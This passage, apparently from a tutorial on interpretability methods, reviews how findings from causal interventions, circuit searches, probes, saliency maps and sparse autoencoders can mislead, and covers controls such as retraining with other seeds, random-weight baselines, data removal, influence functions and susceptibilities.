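DAS rotates the activations, so it can find a variable only if the variable lies along straight directions, which the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any invertible mapping instead of only rotations, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions.

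The most important condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and set the activations to make the network output it. The computation we wanted to attribute to the network then happens in the mapping. The practice network doesn't meet this condition, because "dogs" and "fences" produce the same hidden activations.

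Gradient descent can find such mappings in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the task of supplying the recipient's name. With a non-linear mapping, they aligned an algorithm for this task to untrained models with 100% accuracy. They could also align it to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In the network that compares pairs, the equality variables seemed hard to reach in the third layer with rotations, but could be found almost equally well in every layer with non-linear mappings. So even a claim about *where* a network stores something can depend on the mappings we allow.

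Testing a mapping on new kinds of input reveals some of this problem. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. They suggest using linear mappings when there is reason to think the model stores a property linearly, and otherwise weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers face the same trade-off with probes, because a larger probe can memorise more of the answers.

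The linear restriction helps, but Rozner and Shain (2026) argue in *Perturbation* that linear DAS can still find structure in untrained models, where there should be none, and can miss non-linear structure in trained ones. They instead fine-tune a model on one altered example, such as "a glam quacks" in place of "a duck quacks", and measure which other sentences the change affects, without searching for directions. If "glam" also replaces "duck" in other sentences about the bird, but not where "duck" is a verb, the model treats the two meanings differently.

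They used this method to compare two uses of the ending "-er", as in "teacher" and "taller". The spread of the changes separated the two uses with a score of 0.89 in trained RoBERTa-large and 0.52 in an untrained copy, where 0.5 is chance. This is causal evidence that the model learns about the two uses separately. Unlike DAS, this method doesn't test which units or directions hold the distinction.

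### States the network never enters

An interchange intervention combines activations from two runs, and the combination may never occur in a normal run. In the seasons example from the section on embeddings, spring is at (0.84, 0) and summer is at (0, 0.84). Taking the first coordinate from spring and the second from summer gives (0.84, 0.84), which is well outside the circle.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates must eventually produce points outside the normal activations, unless the normal activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods, including DAS, and found that all three moved activations away from their normal range.

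This isn't always a problem. When we copy h1 and h2 from a singular sentence into a plural one, h4 keeps its plural value, which creates a combination that never occurs normally. But h4 has no effect on y, so the test of h1 and h2 is still valid. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a case pernicious if the unusual state changes the output through a route that is normally inactive, as in the swap through h3 and h4. Whether a case is harmful depends on the claim, since an unusual value of h4 would matter for a claim about h4.

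They also construct a case that doesn't involve a learned direction. The network has three ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and it chooses class A if any unit is active. They take an example from class B and add the average activation for class A minus the average for class B. The network then chooses class A, but for one of the two possible class B examples it does so only because the third unit becomes active, which never happens on normal inputs from either class. A researcher who looked only at the output would count this as a success.

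An unusual state can also affect the output in only some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the same intervention gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the activations move from their normal range.

To reduce the movement, they add a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they average normal activations from inputs that already have the intended values of the variables, and penalise the distance from that average. In a test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty kept the activations closer to normal without lowering the accuracy of DAS. In an artificial task, they trained the rotation on a version of the penalty alone, without comparing outputs. Their measure of divergence was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and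 accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The rotation trained on the penalty also worked better on classes outside its training data. But an inactive route may still have opened even if the distance is smaller, and they have no general way to tell a harmful divergence from a harmless one. In a small model with ReLU or tanh units, we can at least check whether each unit stays within the values it takes on normal inputs.

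### Counting the explanations that pass

These objections raise the question of how many explanations of one network can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Two algorithms for XOR are "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

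They searched in two ways.

- Starting from the network, they ran every possible part of it alone, with everything else removed. They found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 535.8 readings fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.
- Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of units that passed the swap test with 100% accuracy. They found 159 mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

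As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings in the second rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping in the second.

Not all of these explanations conflict. In the practice network, h1 and h3 can produce the right verb without the other two units, and so can h2 and h3, because h1 and h2 are redundant. A count of circuits that work alone will include many such cases. The different interpretations of one circuit are a more serious problem, because they assign different steps to the same units.

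XOR is also an unusually weak test, since it has only four inputs apart from added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model has to do far more than compute a few logic gates, but it also has more units. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. It isn't clear whether the range of things a language model has to do reduces the number of explanations more than its size increases it.

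Preferring the simplest explanation sometimes helps. Of the 15 possible groups of units in the practice network, four pass the swap test for the subject's number, and the smallest consists of h1 and h2. But simplicity didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject an explanation. They also consider whether we need a single explanation at all. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls the output is enough if that is all we want, but to claim that a network computes XOR in a particular way, we need evidence against the other ways.

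### Adding on a circle

The best example of such a claim comes from modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers do this. They used p = 113, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), so there are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

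The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them with the rules

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct remainder. A full turn around the circle doesn't change the cosine, so the network doesn't have to divide.

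One frequency would be enough in principle, but the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.9985, just 0.0015 less than the correct one. If we add the scores for k = 1 and k = 10, the gap grows to 0.15, because an answer that is nearly right on one circle is far off on the other. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies.

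Nanda and colleagues supported this account by analysing the weights and activations, and by ablations in Fourier space, which remove waves of particular frequencies instead of units as in an ordinary ablation. If the network uses this algorithm, removing a frequency it relies on should damage its answers, and removing the others should do little or no harm. They report that the ablations confirmed the algorithm. This is much stronger evidence than a circular plot or a peak at some frequency, since both can appear in embeddings that are useless for arithmetic.

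The account also helped explain grokking, which these networks show during training. They first memorise the training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, start to answer new ones correctly. Using measures based on the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues found that the circular structure grows gradually before the sudden improvement, which comes as the network removes what it had memorised. An explanation that merely fitted the finished network would probably not have revealed this.

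Even so, a similar network may add differently. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that some training settings lead to another algorithm, which they called the Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock described above. It also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that angle gives 6, the correct sum. In general, the midpoint is

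cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The first factor is close to 0 when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so this frequency then provides almost no information about their sum. In the Clock, by contrast, the scores depend only on a + b − c. Comparing the scores for pairs with the same sum can therefore distinguish the two algorithms, while a plot of the embeddings can't, because both have circles.

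The basis we use to analyze a network also affects which algorithm we think it has learned. Small transformers that learned modular *multiplication* seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a more complicated method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the analysis produced this spread of frequencies. If the modulus p is prime, we can write every number from 1 to p − 1 as the remainder of a power of one well-chosen number after division by p, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. With p = 7, for example, 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³, so 2 × 6 has the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent instead of size, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

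In a general language model, circles of this kind may be only part of the mechanism. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "What month is four months after June?" They fine-tuned it only to make the circles for the two numbers in the question more regular, with no training on the answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. This gain alone doesn't show that the more regular circles caused the improvement.

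They checked this by copying the cleaner circles from the fine-tuned model into the original one. Accuracy rose only to 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions had just as little effect. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. So the fine-tuning must also have changed something outside the circles, and the original model couldn't use cleaner circles alone.

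## Would the finding survive retraining, other data and a random network?

An intervention shows how one trained network works, but another network trained on the same task may work differently. For example, small transformers can learn to add with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, depending on the training settings. This doesn't matter if we only want to understand the network we have. But a claim about what networks learn from a kind of training covers every network that training could have produced, and an experiment on one network tests only one of them.

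If a finding holds in all of n networks trained with different seeds, we can be 95% confident that it holds for at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of all seeds. That lower bound is 5% for one network, 55% for five, 74% for ten and 97% for a hundred. The names model is small enough that training a hundred copies is practical.

### What to compare across seeds

Unit numbers don't correspond across networks, because reordering a network's units along with their weights doesn't change its predictions. So unit 776 in one LSTM has no special connection with unit 776 in a retrained copy. It makes more sense to compare what the units do, how many are involved, and how large their effects are.

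For example, suppose a second seed gave the practice network output weights of 8 on h1 and 0 on h2, instead of 4 on each.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Verb chosen | agrees with the subject | agrees with the subject |
| Units that carry the subject's number to the output | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in loss without one of these units | 0.018 | 0.69 |
| Rise in loss without all of them | 0.69 | 0.69 |

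The claim that the network chooses the verb with units that carry the subject's number holds for both networks, but the claim that no single number unit is necessary holds only for the first. Similarly, nearly all of the 20 Italian LSTMs stored the subject's number with the same pattern of gates, but they differed in how many units they needed.

### Fifty training runs

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All 50 transformers learned from the same collection of 300 billion tokens. The seed determined the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

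Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds of the same size, but the individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share we'd expect by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. With four equally common answers, models trained from two different seeds would therefore agree on about 62% of the questions. An explanation of why one model gives a particular answer may not apply to a copy trained from another seed, even if their overall accuracy is the same.

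Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss and unusually low final accuracy. At that rate, a researcher who trained only one model of this size would have a one in five chance of studying an outlier, with no other runs to compare it with.

Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as part of speech, improved at similar points in training across seeds and model sizes. This is good evidence that small transformers acquire decodable information with consistent timing. It doesn't show that they use the same number of units for it, or that removing those units has the same effect in each model. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the batches, so the comparison also can't show which of them caused a difference between runs.

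### Random weights as a control

A finding can recur after retraining for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, because the architecture or the text may be enough to produce it. To check this, we can keep the architecture, replace the learned weights with random ones, and repeat the whole analysis. Random-label controls for probes keep the trained network but make the task meaningless by assigning its labels at random.

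In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this control to methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They randomised the classifier's layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after.

- Guided Backpropagation barely changed, even when all the weights were random. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU unit.
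- Plain gradient maps changed substantially.
- Gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of the object, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. The outline came from multiplying the gradients by the image itself.

A Guided Backpropagation map that looks convincing is therefore poor evidence of what a classifier learned. This result doesn't discredit gradients in general, and it doesn't carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the test on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. After randomisation, the integrated gradients had a typical cosine similarity to the originals of about 0. They suggest that the input pattern largely disappears when we add up the scores of a word's many embedding coordinates.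 They checked only a few examples.

The outcome can also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on these images.

Passing the test shows only that a method responds to the weights. In the practice network, the plain gradient would pass because it depends on the weights, but it ranks the nearer noun above the subject.

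### Readable features in untrained transformers

The same question applies to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. Researchers often judge them by asking a language model to describe each feature and then predict, from the description alone, where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies.

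In many settings, the features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding. This suggests that the random transformers scored well because they still turn each token into a consistent pattern of activations. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about that word.

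Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we'd expect if they stood for something more abstract. In the random models, most features still responded to only one or a few tokens. The gap in description scores was also wider in the smallest models, so this test may be somewhat more informative for a model with 70 million parameters than for one with 7 billion.

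A high average score is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has recovered something the model learned. But an individual feature can still be genuine, and the result doesn't affect experiments that change a feature and measure the model's output.

### A hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning this control into a statistical test. We apply the method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, then compute

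p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The paper tests linear probes on BERT in this way, with 100 random copies. A probe for film-review sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than the same probe on random networks. A probe for part of speech did significantly better than on random networks only at the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about part of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the words, which a random network also preserves.

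The right null depends on the question. To find out what the layers of Pythia-160M add to its embeddings, the paper kept the learned embeddings and randomised everything after them. A probe predicted the coordinates of places from the embeddings alone with an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer, and was significantly higher than that with the trained layers. Most of the information was therefore already in the embeddings, which a comparison with guessing wouldn't reveal.

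A network can fail this test and still use the property, as the practice network shows. Suppose we give its four hidden units small random weights on the four inputs that describe the two nouns. Tanh is nearly linear around zero, so the hidden layer is close to a linear copy of the input. A probe can then read the subject's number with 100% accuracy, as in the original network, and p is 1. But the interventions on h1 and h2 show that the original network does use the subject's number. The test measures whether training made a property easier to decode. In this case training would only have had to preserve the subject's number and discard the rest, such as whether the noun is living, which the random network still carries.

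### How much do circuits vary?

A finding can also change when we keep the same network and vary only the analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies methods that search for a circuit, the small set of connections responsible for a behaviour. These methods estimate each connection's importance on many inputs, average the estimates, and keep the connections with the highest averages.

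They repeated the search in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using 100 resamples of each dataset. Each resample drew examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. The Jaccard overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) was 0.56 on average, so two circuits of 20 connections would share about 14. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 0.80, or about 18 shared connections.

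Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. When the instruction-tuned Llama model was given the task of predicting a later year than the one in the prompt, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections.

Some of the low overlaps are less surprising because the circuits explained little of the model's behaviour. On the task of supplying the recipient's name, the circuits in this model gave a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82% of inputs. On the task with years, most circuits differed from the full model on only about 20% of inputs but still overlapped little, which is stronger evidence of a problem with the search.

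Some of the variation comes from approximation error, because most of these methods estimate a connection's effect from gradients. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also computed the exact effects. A connection's exact effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average, while the gradient estimate often varied by more than its average.

Redundancy can also produce low overlap. The practice network's two smallest working circuits, h1 with h3 and h2 with h3, work in the same way but have an overlap of only one third. Low overlap is therefore a reason not to present one circuit as *the* mechanism, but it doesn't show that the circuits implement conflicting algorithms.

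Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. In the names model, we can avoid both the approximation and the sampling by running the model on every context. We still have to choose a replacement value, so it's worth reporting how the result changes with that choice.

### Changing the training data

To find out why a network learned something, we have to change its training conditions. For example, removing the months' co-occurrences showed that they weren't necessary for the circle of months. For a language model, this usually means removing part of the training text and retraining from scratch.

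Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied whether models memorise phrases like "a beautiful five days" or learn the pattern from related phrases. The construction is rare, and it is odd because "a" normally doesn't go with a plural noun. They removed every example of it from a training corpus made for small models, trained new models on the rest, and tested whether these preferred the correct form to scrambled versions.

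The new models scored lower than models trained on the full corpus but still about 41 percentage points above chance, so direct examples helped but weren't necessary. The new models also scored well above comparable baselines with artificial constructions, such as a different word order, which makes it less likely that they would accept any unusual phrase.

A study of this kind depends on the filter, because a few examples that it misses could explain the result. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used grammatical analysis to find direct evidence for two constructions in a corpus of 100 million words. It deliberately removed some harmless sentences too, to lower the risk of missing relevant ones, and included a manual check of a sample. The filters removed only 0.22% of sentences for one construction and 0.067% for the other, so having less text is unlikely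 by itself to affect the results much.

If the direct examples aren't necessary, which sentences do the models learn from? Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sentence counted slightly less. The estimated effect of removing sentence i on a behaviour f is

(1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

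where N is the number of training sentences, g_i is the gradient of the loss on sentence i with respect to the model's weights, and q is the gradient of f. The matrix H describes how the average loss curves around the trained weights. The estimate is unreliable for neural networks, partly because training seldom ends at an exact minimum of the loss, so Dai and colleagues checked it by retraining.

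In one study, researchers examined 15 grammatical phenomena in transformers with about 67 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. For each phenomenon, they set aside the direct examples and ranked the remaining sentences by influence. They then removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model with the same starting weights and data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies.

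| Sentences removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Most influential for the phenomenon | Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than with matched random sentences |
| Most influential for a different phenomenon | Accuracy fell by a median of 0.3 points compared with the full corpus |

The first effect appeared for all 15 phenomena and in all five pairs of starting weights and data order. This is strong evidence that the selected sentences matter for a particular phenomenon rather than for grammar in general. The selected sentences often shared part of the grammatical structure of the direct examples. Sharing words with the test sentences mattered less, since removing sentences chosen for their vocabulary did less damage.

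The largest falls were generally on phenomena the models hadn't learned well to begin with. The direct examples also stayed in the training data, so the experiment shows that the indirect evidence contributes, but not that it would be enough alone. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Oba and colleagues that inserted invented words into the training text. The models learned how to use a word from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

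Sindlinger and colleagues also tested influence functions by training models on data with and without a chosen phenomenon or fact. High-influence sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the phenomenon. A list of influential sentences therefore provides hypotheses, and testing them requires retraining the model without those sentences.

We could run such a test on the names model by removing every name that contains "mm" from the training data, retraining, and checking whether the model still predicts a second m after "em". We'd need to do this with several seeds and, for each seed, train a comparison model with the same number of randomly chosen names removed instead.

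### Susceptibilities

Retraining gives one answer per run and takes a lot of compute for larger models. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a way to estimate how a component would respond to a slight shift in the training data, without training again. Suppose a share h of the data comes from a new source, such as computer code, and the rest from the original one. The susceptibility of a component is

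χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

φ measures how much the loss on the original data rises when we vary the component's weights and hold the others fixed. The angle brackets stand for an average over many possible settings of the weights near the trained ones, in which settings with a lower loss count more. n is the size of the dataset, and β controls how strongly the loss affects this weighting.

We don't have to change the data to compute this derivative, because it equals a covariance under the original data:

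χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. In practice, a program starts at the trained weights, takes many small, noisy training steps that stay close to them, and records both quantities along the way. The new data can be a single token in its context.

A simplified example with three settings of a component's weights shows what the sign means.

| Component's weights | Rise in average loss | Rise in loss on token A | Rise in loss on token B |
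|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly altered | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Altered more | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

For token A, ΔL is 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives χ = −0.027. Damaging the component makes A harder to predict, so the component seems to support that prediction. For token B, χ is +0.013, so the component seems to suppress the prediction. Baker and colleagues subtract each component's average over all tokens before interpreting the sign.

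They applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads. They computed the susceptibility of every head to many thousands of tokens, then applied principal component analysis to the results. The first component was nearly the same for all heads and mainly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second separated the five heads of the "induction circuit" from the other 11. This circuit continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting "Art" after "Prior" if "Prior Art" occurred earlier.

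Researchers had already identified these heads by other means, so the result is a successful check of the method. It held in all four seeds that Baker and colleagues tried, but it could still fail in up to about half of all seeds. The second component accounted for less than 2% of the variance in each layer, so we wouldn't know to single it out without a reason to look beyond the dominant pattern.

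In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M. They described each of 780,000 tokens in context by the susceptibilities of the model's heads and grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities. This produced 510 readable clusters, including ones for words such as "thus" and "therefore", exponents in formulas, and opening brackets in multiple-choice questions. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

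Half of the clusters matched features of sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because autoencoders also find readable features in transformers with random weights. Running the same clustering on an untrained Pythia-14M would help show how much of the structure comes from training.

Susceptibilities approximate the causal effect of changing the data, much as an input gradient approximates the effect of changing a word. They describe the response to a very small change, near the weights that training has already reached, so we can't use them to infer what a model would have learned if a construction had been missing from the start. Baker and colleagues also note that how the sampling settings affect the estimates is poorly understood. For a model that trains in minutes, we can compare the estimated responses with those of models retrained on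 slightly different data.
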